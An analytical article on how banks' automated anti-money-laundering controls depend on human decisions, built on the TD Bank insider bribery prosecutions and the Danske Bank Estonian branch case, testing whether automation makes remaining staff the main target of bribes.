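# Bribed bank staff and automated anti-money-laundering controls

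## How a bank's anti-money-laundering controls work and where people still decide

Money laundering means moving or disguising the proceeds of crime so that they look lawful. Governments require banks to guard against it. The rules, software and staff that banks use to detect, stop and report it are called anti-money-laundering (AML) controls. Software does most of the monitoring because a large bank handles billions of payments, too many for staff to read. Staff still open accounts, fill in parts of the official forms, judge which of the software's warnings matter and unblock cards for customers who ask.

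Some criminals bribe the bank employees who still make these decisions. One explanation is that when software handles the routine checks, launderers have to concentrate their bribes on the few employees left with discretion. Whether that is right depends a good deal on which employees have discretion and what each of them can do.

### What the law requires

The main US statute is the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), which dates from 1970. It obliges a bank to run an AML programme with at least five elements: internal policies and controls, a named person in charge, staff training, an independent audit, and continuing checks on customers in proportion to the risk they pose. Prosecutors set out that list in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (2024), the charges to which TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty. They added that a bank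 of that size needs an effective automated monitoring system to meet its duties, so for large banks the software is in effect compulsory. For the work that follows a warning, regulators ask for people: the examiners' manual, the FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, calls for adequate and experienced staff. (The FFIEC is the council through which US bank regulators agree common standards.)

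In April 2026 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which receives banks' reports, proposed changing these rules to let banks shift effort towards higher-risk customers. Morrison Foerster's newsletter *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the programme rules as proposals in late October.

Bribing a bank employee is a separate crime. Section 215 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title applies both to a person who corruptly offers anything of value to influence the bank's business and to an employee who corruptly asks for or accepts it. The maximum penalty is 30 years in prison and a fine of $1 million or three times the bribe, whichever is greater. For a bribe worth $1,000 or less, the maximum prison term drops to one year. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Receiving Commissions or Gifts for Procuring Loans*,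 prosecutors must prove that the employee took the thing of value in return for being influenced or rewarded in connection with bank business. The statute exempts ordinary salary and fees, so earning a bonus on a suspicious client's business does not by itself count as taking a bribe.

### One customer, from opening to closure

When a small trading company that expects to deposit a lot of cash applies for an account, an employee takes its papers, checks identification, asks who really owns the business and enters the answers. Software can store those answers and compare them with other records, but a person has to establish that they are true. TD Bank, for example, required customers to be present when staff opened an account or issued a debit card, but prosecutors found that it had no adequate control to enforce this.

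US regulators have been loosening this step. By early 2026, banks no longer had to identify and verify a company's owners again each time it opened an account, and they could get a customer's tax number from a third party, according to a presentation from the UNC School of Law (2026). On November 19, 2026, FinCEN proposed a rule to end the repeat ownership checks for existing business customers. The rule would apply to 8,988 banks, among other firms, and FinCEN estimates that companies and other legal entities open about 5.46 million accounts a year, according to Gayed (2026) in *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*, an investor newsletter. In August 2026, FinCEN had already exempted domestic companies from reporting their owners to the government. A false answer given when a company opens its first account is therefore likely to go uncorrected for longer than before.

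Now the company's owner brings in $40,000 in cash. The bank must send FinCEN a currency transaction report (CTR) within 15 days of any cash transaction above $10,000. The CTR must name the account holder and the conductor, the person who physically carries out the transaction. Software can add up the cash and complete much of the form. TD Bank's system filled in the account holder's details in advance, but it could not supply the conductor's name because only the teller knew who was at the counter. If the teller leaves the pre-filled name in place, the bank files a report that looks complete but omits the person investigators would most want to find.

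Once the money is in the account, transaction monitoring software checks payments against a set of scenarios, each of which is a rule with a threshold. Two scenarios at TD Bank flagged personal accounts that took in more than $10,000 or sent out more than $9,000 over five days. FFIEC describes a filter for repeated cash transactions of around $3,000 that add up to $30,000 in 15 days, a pattern that suggests a customer is keeping each deposit small to avoid a CTR. More advanced systems compare an account's activity with its own history or with that of similar customers. The software raises an alert when activity matches a scenario, but it can only check payments that the bank feeds into it. TD Bank left out 92% of its transactions by number.

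Branch staff are a second source of warnings because they can notice things that payment data doesn't show, such as a customer refusing to produce identification or the same person repeatedly operating accounts in other people's names. TD Bank employees who noticed such things were supposed to send the AML unit a form called an unusual transaction referral (UTR). The unit's staff took in these referrals by hand, which prosecutors described as slow and laborious.

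Each alert goes to an analyst, who looks at the account's history, what the bank knows about the customer, and outside material such as news reports. The analyst either clears the alert or escalates it. Escalated cases usually go to a final decision-maker, either one person or a committee, who decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), the bank's confidential report to FinCEN. The bank must file a SAR on transactions of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect laundering. FFIEC calls the decision "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to review the bank's process rather than second-guess individual decisions, unless a failure to file is significant or comes with evidence of bad faith.

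Two details of this stage give staff more discretion than one might expect. The first is that the legal deadline for filing a SAR, 30 days (60 if the bank has no suspect), runs from when a reviewer determines that the activity is suspicious, not from when the software raises the alert. The second is that decisions *not* to file now leave less of a record. FFIEC's older text still says that banks should document these decisions, but FinCEN clarified in October 2025 that they do not have to. The large banks' lobby wants that guidance made into a rule, as its general counsel told Congress in May 2026 (*Testimony of John Court*). Less paperwork may well be sensible for honest analysts with thousands of innocent alerts to clear, but it also leaves an auditor with less to check if one of those analysts is dishonest.

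While questions are open, the bank can block a card or freeze some of the account's activity. If the customer complains, an employee hears the explanation. Under a joint statement that US regulators issued in September 2026, banks may tell a customer that a restriction could relate to suspected fraud, and may ask about the source of the money or the purpose of a payment, as long as they do not reveal a SAR. Staff can then lift the block. At TD Bank, employees in ordinary branches were able to get debit cards unblocked or replaced.

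The last step is deciding whether to close the account. Filing a SAR does not close it, and FFIEC leaves the decision to the bank even when police ask it to keep the account open so they can watch it. If the account stays open and the activity continues, the bank reviews it again after 90 days and can file another report. TD Bank took nearly four months on average to close an account between 2018 and 2021, and for much of the decade starting in 2014, a single AML employee handled the thousands of closure requests that branches sent each year.

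### The size of the machinery

FinCEN received 21.5 million CTRs and 4.8 million SARs in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, up from 4.3 million SARs in fiscal 2022, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). For calendar 2025, Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 4.105 million SARs, of which banks, savings associations and credit unions filed 2.193 million. Thomson Reuters notes that the lower total leaves out follow-up reports on activity a bank has already reported, roughly 15% of all filings, and this seems to explain the difference. In the United Kingdom, the authorities received 866,616 SARs in 2024-25, about 85% of them from banking, according to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). British firms also ended 453,230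 customer relationships over financial crime in 2024/25, ten times the 45,091 of 2016/17, according to *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator.

Alerts are much harder to count. FinCEN's review gives no figure for them, and estimates of how many are false appear mainly in the trade press and in material from software vendors. *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring*, an article by the vendor Sanction Scanner, cites a McKinsey figure of more than 90% at most banks and a 2025 benchmark of 85–90% from the research firm Everest Group. The trade magazine Retail Banker International repeats a figure of 95%. If those figures are roughly right, and each true alert led to one SAR, the 2.193 million SARs of 2025 would imply between 15 million and 44 million alerts. This estimate is crude because one SAR can cover several alerts and some SARs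 begin with a branch referral or a fraud team. Still, analysts plainly clear most of the alerts they review, so a corrupt clearance would be one among a great many honest ones.

This work takes a lot of labour. Everest Group puts a first review at 30 to 45 minutes, so a bank with 1,000 alerts a day needs 500 to 750 hours of analysts' time daily, or some 60 to 95 people. Court speaks of "tens of thousands of bank employees" in AML work, and public headcounts get little more precise than that. Banking Exchange's undated article *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* reports a survey by Court's organisation, the Bank Policy Institute, which found that banks spend 21.41 staff hours on each SAR, against FinCEN's estimate of 1.98. The institute lobbies for lighter reporting. Its survey counted review and oversight as well as the filing itself, which presumably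 explains much of the gap.

1LoD's *The 2025 Financial Crime Benchmarking Survey & Report* (2026) found that 38% of banks had automated less than a quarter of their AML and customer-identification processes, and that banks saw high manual workloads as a key operating challenge. An automation vendor sponsored the survey, so its findings warrant some caution, but Court also describes reporting as highly manual. Banks may automate more. EY found in 2025 that most of the Nordic banks it surveyed planned to invest in AI for transaction monitoring, though they also expected the number of alerts to rise.

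### Five human powers

The people along this route hold quite different powers, and a launderer would pay for each of them for a different reason.

| Power | Who typically holds it | What a bribe could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the facts the software relies on | Branch staff, tellers | An account for an absent or false owner; a CTR without the real conductor |
| Clearing alerts | AML analysts, SAR decision-makers | A finding that suspicious activity is innocent |
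| Lifting blocks | Branch, card and operations staff | A working card or account after a freeze |
| Referring suspicions from the branch | Tellers, branch managers | Silence |
| Setting the rules | AML managers, technologists | A scenario switched off, or a threshold set too high |

Only clearing alerts and lifting blocks are exception handling in the strict sense. An exception-handler decides the cases that an automated system cannot settle, or overrides what the system has done. In both of these jobs the software has already caught something and a person lets it go. (The decision to keep a reported customer's account open belongs here too.)

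A teller who is bribed to open an account for someone who isn't present supplies false information before any alert has gone off, and the software then processes that information correctly. Branch staff can also be bribed not to report suspicious behavior, which removes a warning that the software could never have produced. Both kinds of bribe would have been worth paying even in a bank with no monitoring software.

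Setting the monitoring rules is the most far-reaching power, because one changed threshold affects every customer. It is probably also the hardest to obtain through bribery, because FFIEC expects banks to restrict access to the monitoring system, require the BSA compliance officer or senior management to approve changes, and have someone independent test the result. One such test checks whether activity just below a threshold should have led to SARs. Honest managers can also weaken the rules to save money, which helps launderers just as much without a bribe.

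### The claim in three parts

The claim that automation makes the remaining staff the target for bribes combines three claims, and a case can support one of them without supporting the others.

The control that the launderer got past must have been largely automated. This condition applies to that control rather than to the whole bank, because a bank may have sophisticated automated monitoring but investigate manually. Software that did not cover the payments in question hardly counts.

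The bribed employee must also have been the reason the money got through. Showing this requires proof of a payment and some reason to think the money would have been stopped without it. If a launderer gave tellers gift cards but the monitoring system was not detecting the deposits anyway, the bribe may have made little difference.

The third part is that automation made that person a more attractive target. This is the hardest to show, because criminals bribed bank clerks long before banks had computers, so a single conviction cannot settle it. The evidence would have to show that bribes are more common or larger where software has taken over the surrounding checks than where it has not, or that bribes have shifted from the employees whom software replaced to those who can overrule it.

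## What bribed employees did at TD Bank

Between 2019 and 2023, launderers bribed TD Bank employees in two separate schemes. In one, a man who deposited hundreds of millions of dollars in cash gave branch staff gift cards. In the other, networks sending money to Colombia paid branch staff to open accounts and issue debit cards. The bank admitted the facts of both when it pleaded guilty in October 2024, and by October 2026 four employees who took part had also pleaded guilty. The details of their cases show what most of the bribes bought, which is needed to judge whether automation had much to do with them.

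### What the court papers can prove

Most of the detail comes from two overlapping documents from October 2024: the charges that the U.S. Department of Justice filed against the bank, and a statement of facts, which is the account of events that a defendant admits as part of a plea agreement. In the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, the bank agreed that the account was "true and accurate" and that prosecutors would have proved it beyond a reasonable doubt at trial. That makes it about as good as public evidence gets on the bank's own forms, software and internal emails.

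It is weaker evidence about the bribes themselves. The bank as an institution was not a party to the deals between launderers and employees, and it accepted some facts that the government had learned from third parties and described to it. For instance, the stated purpose of the gift cards is based on the account of the man who handed them out.

The individual cases are the better source for what any one employee did, but some case documents are more reliable than others. A criminal complaint is an investigator's sworn account, written to justify charges before anyone has challenged it. A guilty plea is much stronger evidence, but it doesn't necessarily cover every detail of the complaint, and figures can change between the two. Oscar Nunez-Flores was the first employee police arrested. In the complaint against him, the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Oscar Marcelo Nunez-Flores*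 (2023), an agent estimated that about $1,916,000 had gone through three of his accounts to Colombia "and elsewhere". In the later charges, the total for Colombia from those accounts was $1,701,481.

These papers cannot show how common bribery was at TD Bank, because prosecutors described the people they had caught, not a random sample of branches. In the regulators' parallel case, the bank admitted only what it had already admitted to the Justice Department (FinCEN, *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty*, 2024).

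### Gift cards for cash deposits

Da Ying Sze, whom branch staff knew as David, moved about $474 million through TD Bank between January 2018 and February 2021, using branches in New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Maine and Florida. He had tried many financial institutions and said TD Bank's policies were by far the most permissive. In February 2022 he pleaded guilty to offences that included bribing bank employees and conducting laundering-related transactions worth more than $653 million across all the institutions he used.

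David relied on nominees, people whose names are on accounts that someone else controls. Some of them opened accounts for shell companies, which have no real business. Others lent him existing accounts that had never attracted suspicion. David went into a branch with the account holder, deposited the cash himself, and quickly sent the money out by wire or by official bank check, which the bank guarantees. He told some employees that he was running business money through personal accounts because the fees were lower.

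On July 21, 2020, a camera in a Midtown Manhattan branch photographed him making a $372,000 cash transaction while the account holder sat in the background. He put through another $290,000 at a second branch the same day and bought 14 official bank checks during the two visits.

Nine days later the bank filed a currency transaction report (CTR) on the $372,000. The report should have named David as the person who conducted the transaction, but it listed the account holders as acting on their own behalf. The bank filed 564 CTRs with this error between June 2019 and February 2021, covering $412,876,589, or about $732,000 per report. Only 20 of the reports on his network's accounts contained any sign of him. The bank eventually filed suspicious activity reports on the network, but those also left David out and covered only about 70% of the suspicious activity.

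The currency transaction report (CTR) is this scheme's best example of an automated control that depends on a person for its last step. The form came pre-filled with the account holder's details, so a teller who left them unchanged produced a false report.

That also makes it hard to say how much the gift cards mattered. David gave out more than $57,000 worth of them, which he said was to ensure that employees kept processing his transactions. But dozens of employees at numerous branches filed the false CTRs, and prosecutors do not say how many of them took anything. An employee who was busy, badly trained or accepted what was on the screen would have filed the same form as one who had taken a bribe. Some staff did warn the AML unit about him, and the deposits still continued. It is therefore doubtful that the scheme as a whole needed the gift cards, even if they kept staff at particular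 branches cooperative.

#### Wilfredo Aquino

The link between gift cards and false reports is clearer in the case of Wilfredo Aquino, an assistant store manager in Midtown Manhattan. (TD Bank calls its branches stores.) David's network laundered more money through this branch than through any other, and nobody there processed more of its transactions than Aquino, according to the IRS's *TD Bank insider pleads guilty to facilitating $2m in money laundering* (2026).

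From 2019 to February 2021 Aquino processed about 1,680 official bank checks for the network, worth more than $92 million. Nearly all of them required a CTR because cash deposits of over $10,000 paid for them. Aquino knew that David was making the deposits but never named him as the conductor. He also knew that the bank had closed other accounts linked to David for suspicious activity, and a colleague had told him that David's activity "looks like money laundering". In February 2021 Aquino handled three more transactions for David in a third party's account, totalling almost $2 million in cash.

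In return, Aquino took gift cards worth over $11,000, or about $6.50 for each check. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey's *Two TD Bank Insiders Sentenced for Facilitating Money Laundering, Fraud* reports that a court sentenced him to 46 months in prison in July 2026. (The second insider, Edward Low, helped fraudsters take over customers' accounts, which is a different kind of case.) Aquino pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and not to the separate crime of taking bribes as a bank employee, but prosecutors describe the gift cards as payment for his help, including his help with the three transactions in February 2021.

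The checks he processed came to about 19% of the money that David moved through TD Bank, and his gift cards came to about 19% of what David gave out. Both of David's totals are rough, so the match may be a coincidence, but it is also what one would expect if David tipped staff roughly in proportion to the money they handled and did not pay extra to whoever filled in the CTR.

### Debit cards for Colombia

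The second scheme involved depositing money in American accounts and withdrawing it from cash machines in Colombia. FinCEN had already designated this method as a risk for the industry. TD Bank suited the scheme well because it charged no fee for these withdrawals on some accounts.

Five branch employees opened accounts that were used to move more than $39 million to Colombia through 194,940 withdrawals, averaging about $200 each. Prosecutors also attribute $39 million to a single laundering network, which used about thirty TD Bank accounts between November 2019 and November 2022. The two totals must overlap, but they cannot cover exactly the same money, because only two of the five employees opened accounts for that network.

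The launderers withdrew $200 at a time, so they needed a great many cards. The bribed employees supplied the cards and dealt with the bank when it became suspicious.

A shell company with a nominee can serve as an account's owner. Launderers usually supplied the company's papers. Nunez-Flores, who worked at a branch in Scotch Plains, New Jersey, also registered some of the companies himself, under names that his co-conspirators gave him, according to the charges in the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Oscar Marcelo Nunez-Flores*.

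Applicants were required to appear in person with original identification, but bribed employees worked from copies. On June 7, 2023, someone emailed an employee at Scotch Plains a Florida company's papers and the passport and visa of its supposed owner, a 77-year-old Colombian woman. Five days later the employee opened the account and recorded her as the person in control. Branch video shows that no customer was with him when he opened another account that month. These details come from the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Leonardo Ayala* (2024), a complaint against a colleague in Florida. It does not name the Scotch Plains employee, but the branch, dates and conduct all match Nunez-Flores. Another insider, an assistant store manager in eastern Florida, opened over a hundred accounts for people who weren't there, one of them while the branch was closed.

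TD Bank's policy allowed 15 debit cards for each business account, but the bank lacked an adequate control to enforce the limit. Bribed employees sometimes issued more than 50 for a single account. In June 2023, Leonardo Ayala, a retail banker in Doral, Florida, was working at the drive-through window when he received an email with about 25 names and dates of birth. Within about an hour he had ordered a card for every name, on an account that someone else had opened in New Jersey, and the bank mailed all of them to a New Jersey address. Those cards moved over $500,000 in two months. Nunez-Flores issued cards to fictitious employees of the shell companies and sent some to Cúcuta, Colombia, himself, with his home address and personal phone number on the package. Before sending them, he used two to withdraw $1,450 from his own branch's cash machine.

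When the bank blocked a card, the launderers could ask the bribed employee to unblock it, which Nunez-Flores occasionally did. In June 2023, after the bank temporarily blocked one of the accounts, he told a co-conspirator that the bank saw the activity as "money laundering". The same month, a third party asked Ayala about an account that had already sent more than $550,000 to Colombia. Ayala looked it up and replied in Spanish that the account was blocked, that the bank had assigned someone to the case, and that he would try to contact that person to find out what it would take to remove the block.

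**The replacement.** If the bank closed an account, the insiders helped open another.

#### How much the bribes made possible

The insiders helped, but the Colombian traffic did not depend on them. Some branches let the network obtain cards with screenshots or photocopies of Venezuelan passports, and it reused the same passports across accounts. Sometimes staff asked for no identification. Prosecutors describe these as lapses in enforcement and do not connect every one to a bribe.

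The totals also suggest that the method would have grown without the five insiders. In 2021, customers withdrew $151.8 million in Colombia from 12,227 TD Bank accounts, up from $28.6 million in 2018. The insiders' accounts sent about a quarter of that 2021 sum over their whole run. Some of the 12,227 accounts must have belonged to people with ordinary reasons to spend money in Colombia, so the comparison doesn't give the insiders' share of the laundering.

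Perhaps the launderers were mainly paying for reliability. A careless teller might accept a photocopy one day and refuse it the next, but a bribed teller knew the accounts, answered email, and could be asked for help when a card stopped working.

### The prosecutions and the price of a bribe

Nunez-Flores opened about 63 accounts with some 628 cards between March 2021 and October 2023. The accounts were used to send $26.9 million to Colombia. He pleaded guilty in January 2026 to laundering conspiracy and to taking bribes, and was due to be sentenced on May 27, according to the Department of Justice's *TD Bank Insider Pleads Guilty to Facilitating Colombian ATM Money Laundering Scheme*. Prosecutors publicised the sentences of Wilfredo Aquino and Ayala but do not appear to have announced one for Nunez-Flores.

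Ayala's case covers only June to November 2023. In that time he issued over 150 debit cards, and people used the accounts and cards in his case to move about $5.5 million in more than 12,000 withdrawals. He took more than $6,000 in bribes and was sentenced in June 2026 to 24 months in prison and three years of supervised release, according to *TD Bank Insider Sentenced to Prison for Accepting Bribes, Laundering Millions* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey.

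Gerardo Aquino, of Hollywood, Florida, who has no known link to Wilfredo, is the most recent to plead guilty. *Former TD Bank worker pleads guilty to $4.8M money laundering* (Once, 2026) reports that between April 2022 and November 2023 he opened fraudulent accounts, handed out hundreds of debit cards and overrode restrictions on accounts that the bank had frozen. He registered 86 of the accounts at a single commercial address in Miami. He resembles one of the five insiders in the bank's case, a retail banker in southern Florida who opened dozens of accounts at one Miami address, but the public papers don't identify him as that banker.

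| Employee | Money moved | Known bribes | Bribes as a share of the money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilfredo Aquino | over $92 million | over $11,000 in gift cards | about 0.012% | 46 months in prison |
| Oscar Nunez-Flores | $26.9 million | at least $20,622 | at least 0.08% | Pleaded guilty in January 2026; no announced sentence found |
| Leonardo Ayala | about $5.5 million | over $6,000 | about 0.11% | 24 months in prison |
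| Gerardo Aquino | about $4.8 million | over $8,000 | about 0.17% | Pleaded guilty in October 2026; sentencing due March 23, 2027 |

The figure for Nunez-Flores is a minimum, because it counts only 37 payments he received through a payment app from one shell company. His usual fee was $500 to $2,500 an account. If he collected that on all 63 accounts, he made between $31,500 and $157,500, or 0.12% to 0.58% of the money. Adding up the second column could count some of the money twice, because Ayala issued cards on accounts that Nunez-Flores seems to have opened.

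The five insiders took bribes ranging from $50 to $2,500 an account. The launderers sent some of the bribes to the insiders' personal TD Bank accounts through Zelle, an American service for paying people directly from a bank account. Sometimes the money came from an account that the insider had opened. In October 2023, shortly after receiving about $400 from a Venezuelan man whose requests he had been handling, Ayala texted an associate that he would stop helping "the venezuelans" until they had paid him in full.

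These are very small sums for the risk of a prison sentence, probably because the launderers had many employees to choose from. TD Bank had over 1,100 branches, opening an account was ordinary work in any of them, and until October 2023 the bank had caught none of the five. If only a handful of employees had been able to let the money through, they would probably have charged more. Ignorance doesn't explain the small sums, because Nunez-Flores and Ayala could both see the money moving through the accounts and recognised the pattern as laundering.

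### What kind of power the launderers bought

Of the five human powers over AML controls, bribed employees at TD Bank used three.

| Power | What bribed employees did with it |
|---|---|
| Entering the facts | Recorded nominees as the people in control; opened accounts for absent customers; issued cards to invented employees; left David's name off CTRs |
| Lifting blocks | Unblocked debit cards; overrode restrictions on frozen accounts |
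| Referring suspicions | Kept processing activity that they recognised as laundering |
| Clearing alerts | Nothing in the public cases |
| Setting the rules | Nothing in the public cases |

Most of these acts involved entering false information at the counter, which a launderer would have had the same reason to bribe employees to do in 1975. Issuing a 16th card was, if anything, even less like getting past an automated control, because the software did not enforce the written limit.

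After the bank closed a customer's account, a bribed branch employee could open a replacement in another name instead of getting the closure reversed. False inputs can therefore undo the work of an honest exception-handler without anyone bribing that person.

Unblocking cards and accounts is true exception handling. Ayala unblocked cards that the bank had restricted because of suspicious activity, and Gerardo Aquino and Nunez-Flores did much the same. If any part of the TD Bank case supports the claim about automation, it is this one. But the public papers don't show how many blocks these men lifted, how much money moved afterwards, or whether software or an analyst had imposed the blocks. If an analyst had, the bribe overcame another person's judgement, which would support the claim less strongly.

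Ayala's offer to contact the person handling a blocked account suggests another way bribed staff could get around the controls. Nothing indicates that this person took a bribe, or even that Ayala reached them. But a bribed branch employee can vouch for a customer, pass on a plausible explanation and ask what documents would help, and an honest colleague deciding the case may have no reason to be suspicious.

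No bribed alert analyst appears in the cases. One reason may be that TD Bank's software left most transactions unmonitored, so launderers had fewer alerts to worry about. Another is that a bribed analyst would be harder to catch. Investigators found Nunez-Flores's name on account papers, his face on video and his phone number on a parcel, whereas an alert cleared for a bribe looks much like the thousands cleared honestly. The absence of such an analyst is evidence about these two schemes, but only weak evidence about alert analysts in general.

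### Why the bank didn't catch them

TD Bank had an early warning in April 2019, when a new intelligence team within its US AML unit studied 74 accounts that were funnelling money to Colombia. The team found that some of the accounts had the same opening date and address, and it identified the branches where the activity was concentrated. It recommended training staff at those branches, looking for similar accounts, reconsidering the rules on account opening, and investigating "inside jobs/involvements".

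The executive responsible for the bank's compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act received the analysis that July, and senior AML executives saw a similar presentation in September. Managers who met that month acknowledged that other banks had tightened their policies and that launderers were moving to TD Bank as a result. They agreed that only a change in branch policy would stop it. Over the next 18 months the bank adopted none of the team's recommendations. Its managers dropped the proposed changes because they would affect the "customer experience" and require extra staff. In July 2020 AML staff tried to set up monitoring of business accounts with unusually many debit cards, but this also failed.

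At least two of the five insiders joined the bank too late for an investigation in 2019 to catch them: Nunez-Flores in October 2020 and Ayala in February 2023. A single inquiry into the staff of 2019 might well have found other people or nobody. But two of the insiders did eventually work at branches on the 2019 list, and one of the five had links to the Colombian withdrawals during two separate periods of employment at the bank. Better rules on opening accounts, or a standing check on those branches, would have had a good chance of catching somebody.

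The later signs were obvious. A New Jersey employee kept opening accounts for companies with Florida addresses. One insider arranged card pickups from his work email. Others received payments into their own TD Bank accounts from accounts they had opened for customers. The bank had records of all this, and simple software, without AI, could have compared employees' personal accounts with the customer accounts they had opened.

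A drug investigation eventually exposed them. A Drug Enforcement Administration agent swore out the complaint against Nunez-Flores on October 27, 2023, and after his arrest the bank helped the police identify the other four. It was able to do so quickly, which suggests that the evidence had been there for some time. Ayala's last recorded payment from the Venezuelan man came on November 7, eleven days after the complaint. *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus*, an analysis of the settlement by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that TD Bank made no timely voluntary disclosure and got only partial credit for cooperating.

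### What the bank changed

On October 30, 2023, TD Bank began removing the five employees from its payroll. It strengthened its controls on opening accounts and issuing debit cards, and lowered the limits on ATM withdrawals in certain countries, including Colombia.

When it pleaded guilty a year later, the bank agreed to pay $1.8 billion in penalties to the Justice Department, improve its AML programme and accept an independent monitor. The plea agreement, which appears in the Toronto-Dominion Bank's *6-K Current report (foreign)*, lists the failure to "adequately address insider risk" among the reasons for the prosecution. TD Bank Group (2024) said that it had set up a board committee to oversee AML work in the United States, strengthened training across the bank and introduced monitoring technology with better detection. American Banker's *Ex-TD employee pleads guilty to helping move $26M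 to Colombia* reports that the bank still had "important milestones" to reach in 2026 and 2027.

Training looks the least likely of these measures to stop another employee like Ayala. TD Bank already required annual AML training and prohibited employees from taking anything of value in exchange for a decision. When federal agents interviewed Ayala in November 2023, he correctly explained money laundering, said that bribery included taking gifts worth more than $25 to open accounts, and described the transfers he had seen at TD Bank as laundering. He also said that nobody had ever paid him, which his later guilty plea contradicts. Training may work better on the tellers who left David's name off CTRs without being paid to.

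The lower withdrawal limits are more promising because they don't depend on anyone at the branch being honest. They make every card less useful to a launderer, including cards a bribed employee has already issued. An enforced cap on the number of cards would work the same way if branch staff could not override it.

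## What the record shows about Danske Bank's Estonian branch

Prosecutors accuse bankers at the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, of running their own laundering business and selling its services to the bank's clients. That would be more ambitious than what TD Bank's insiders did. The public record only partly supports treating the case as the leading example of bribed bank staff, despite the large amount of suspicious money that passed through the branch. It also gives little support to the idea that automation makes the remaining staff worth bribing, because the branch had automated very few of its checks.

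### The clients and the €200 billion

Danske Bank acquired the branch in 2007, when it bought Sampo Bank of Finland. Sampo's Estonian business had long served clients from outside the country, and Danske kept them on in what it called the non-resident portfolio. The Danish law firm Bruun & Hjejle gives the fullest description of these clients in its *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank’s Estonian branch* (2018), written for the bank's board. About 10,000 clients passed through the portfolio between 2007 and 2015, and for most of that period it had between 3,000 and 4,000 at a time. Non-resident clients were 2–4% of the branch's customers in any year but accounted for about 40% of its payments by value. In 2013 they produced 99% of its profits before credit losses.

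Each client had a relationship manager, a banker responsible for a set of clients and for knowing who they were. These managers had a conflict of interest because they looked after the branch's most profitable customers and were also supposed to notice when those customers were laundering money. When police arrested several of them in 2018, Estonia's prosecutor general called them the "first line of defence", according to *Prosecutor General*, a report by the Estonian public broadcaster ERR News.

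Over the nine years, about €200 billion came into the portfolio's accounts from outside and left again. Not all of this was necessarily laundered money. By September 2018, Bruun & Hjejle's investigators had examined about 6,200 clients, starting with those that showed the most signs of risk, and judged nearly all of them suspicious. They expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious too, but did not estimate how large. They also could not establish that any of the money came from crime, which a bank can rarely do from its own records.

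### How strong the evidence is

The best evidence is what Danske Bank admitted in 2022, when it pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy to commit bank fraud. Danske had lied to American banks about the branch's clients and controls so that they would keep processing its dollar payments. About $160 billion from the portfolio went through those banks. Danske agreed to forfeit $2.059 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks*.

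In its guilty plea, Danske admitted that employees in the unit serving these clients conspired with them to hide the nature of their transactions. It also admitted that these employees sometimes created shell companies for clients in return for a "consulting fee". The statement of facts that the Department of Justice attached to the plea doesn't specify whether the employees or the branch kept the fee. It doesn't mention a bribe, and the plea did not depend on anyone having taken one.

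For its investigation, Bruun & Hjejle interviewed 49 people and had access to more than eight million emails and other items. The firm also did other legal work for Danske, so it did not describe the investigation as impartial. It reviewed more than a hundred employees and agents and classed 42 of them as suspicious. The bank reported eight former employees to the police.

The investigators counted a person among the 42 if they found grounds for suspicion that they could not rule out. The grounds included large cash deposits, payments involving suspicious counterparties and relationships with clients. Bruun & Hjejle wrote that they could not determine how much collusion had taken place, and that some of the suspicious activity might have had nothing to do with the branch.

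In April 2023 Estonian prosecutors charged six former employees: Juri Kidjajev, Erik Lidmets, Jevgeni Agnevštšikov, Mihhail Murnikov, Marko Teder and Natalja Komarova. The Baltic Times' *6 people indicted for money laundering in Estonian branch of Danske Bank* (2023) reports that they allegedly laundered $1,611,963,711 and €6,074,878. Together, these amounts are less than 1% of the €200 billion. All six denied the charges when the trial opened, according to The Baltic Times' *Former employees of Danske Bank's Estonian branch plead not guilty* (2023).

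Most of the detail about how the bankers made money comes from leaked police files. *Rinse, Profit, Repeat* (2020), by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, describes one set. OCCRP's *‘The Contract Factory’* (2022) describes a later investigators' report. The files include the bankers' own emails and invoices, which are better evidence than the conclusions police drew from them. But the files are the prosecution's material, the reporters chose what to publish from them, and most of the bankers declined to answer the reporters' questions.

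### Who did the checking

Danske planned to move the branch onto the group's computer system, which would have let headquarters monitor its transactions directly. The executive board dropped the plan in 2008 because it would "simply be too expensive". The bank has admitted that the branch had no automated transaction monitoring for as long as the portfolio existed.

The branch selected certain payments above €500,000 for manual review. In 2014 Estonia's financial regulator found that these reviews were perfunctory and that relationship managers did most of them. It also found many payments below €500,000 that broke the branch's written policies. According to Bruun & Hjejle, the branch generally did not automatically screen incoming payments, although headquarters staff who visited in 2012 noted that it screened outgoing ones against sanctions lists.

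Manual checks can work if the people doing them have time and independence, but the managers at the Estonian branch had neither. Danske's internal auditors concluded in January 2014 that the managers had so many customers that effective monitoring was "in fact impossible". This partly supports Agnevštšikov's statement to the police that he sometimes had 350–400 clients, when about 100 was normal, and that the bank's technical systems were poor. Overwork may well explain some of what the managers missed, but it does not explain selling shell companies.

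The relationship managers collected the facts about a client, reviewed the client's payments and decided whether anything looked wrong. If prosecutors are right, the bankers were useful to launderers because they did most of the checking themselves, and software had not taken over the rest. That would make this a case of corrupt staff controlling the checks, not of an employee undermining an automated system.

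An internal audit memo of August 2014 concluded that an automatic monitoring system would not have been effective at the branch, because so much information was missing from its customer database. Relationship managers were supposed to supply that information.

#### The client committee

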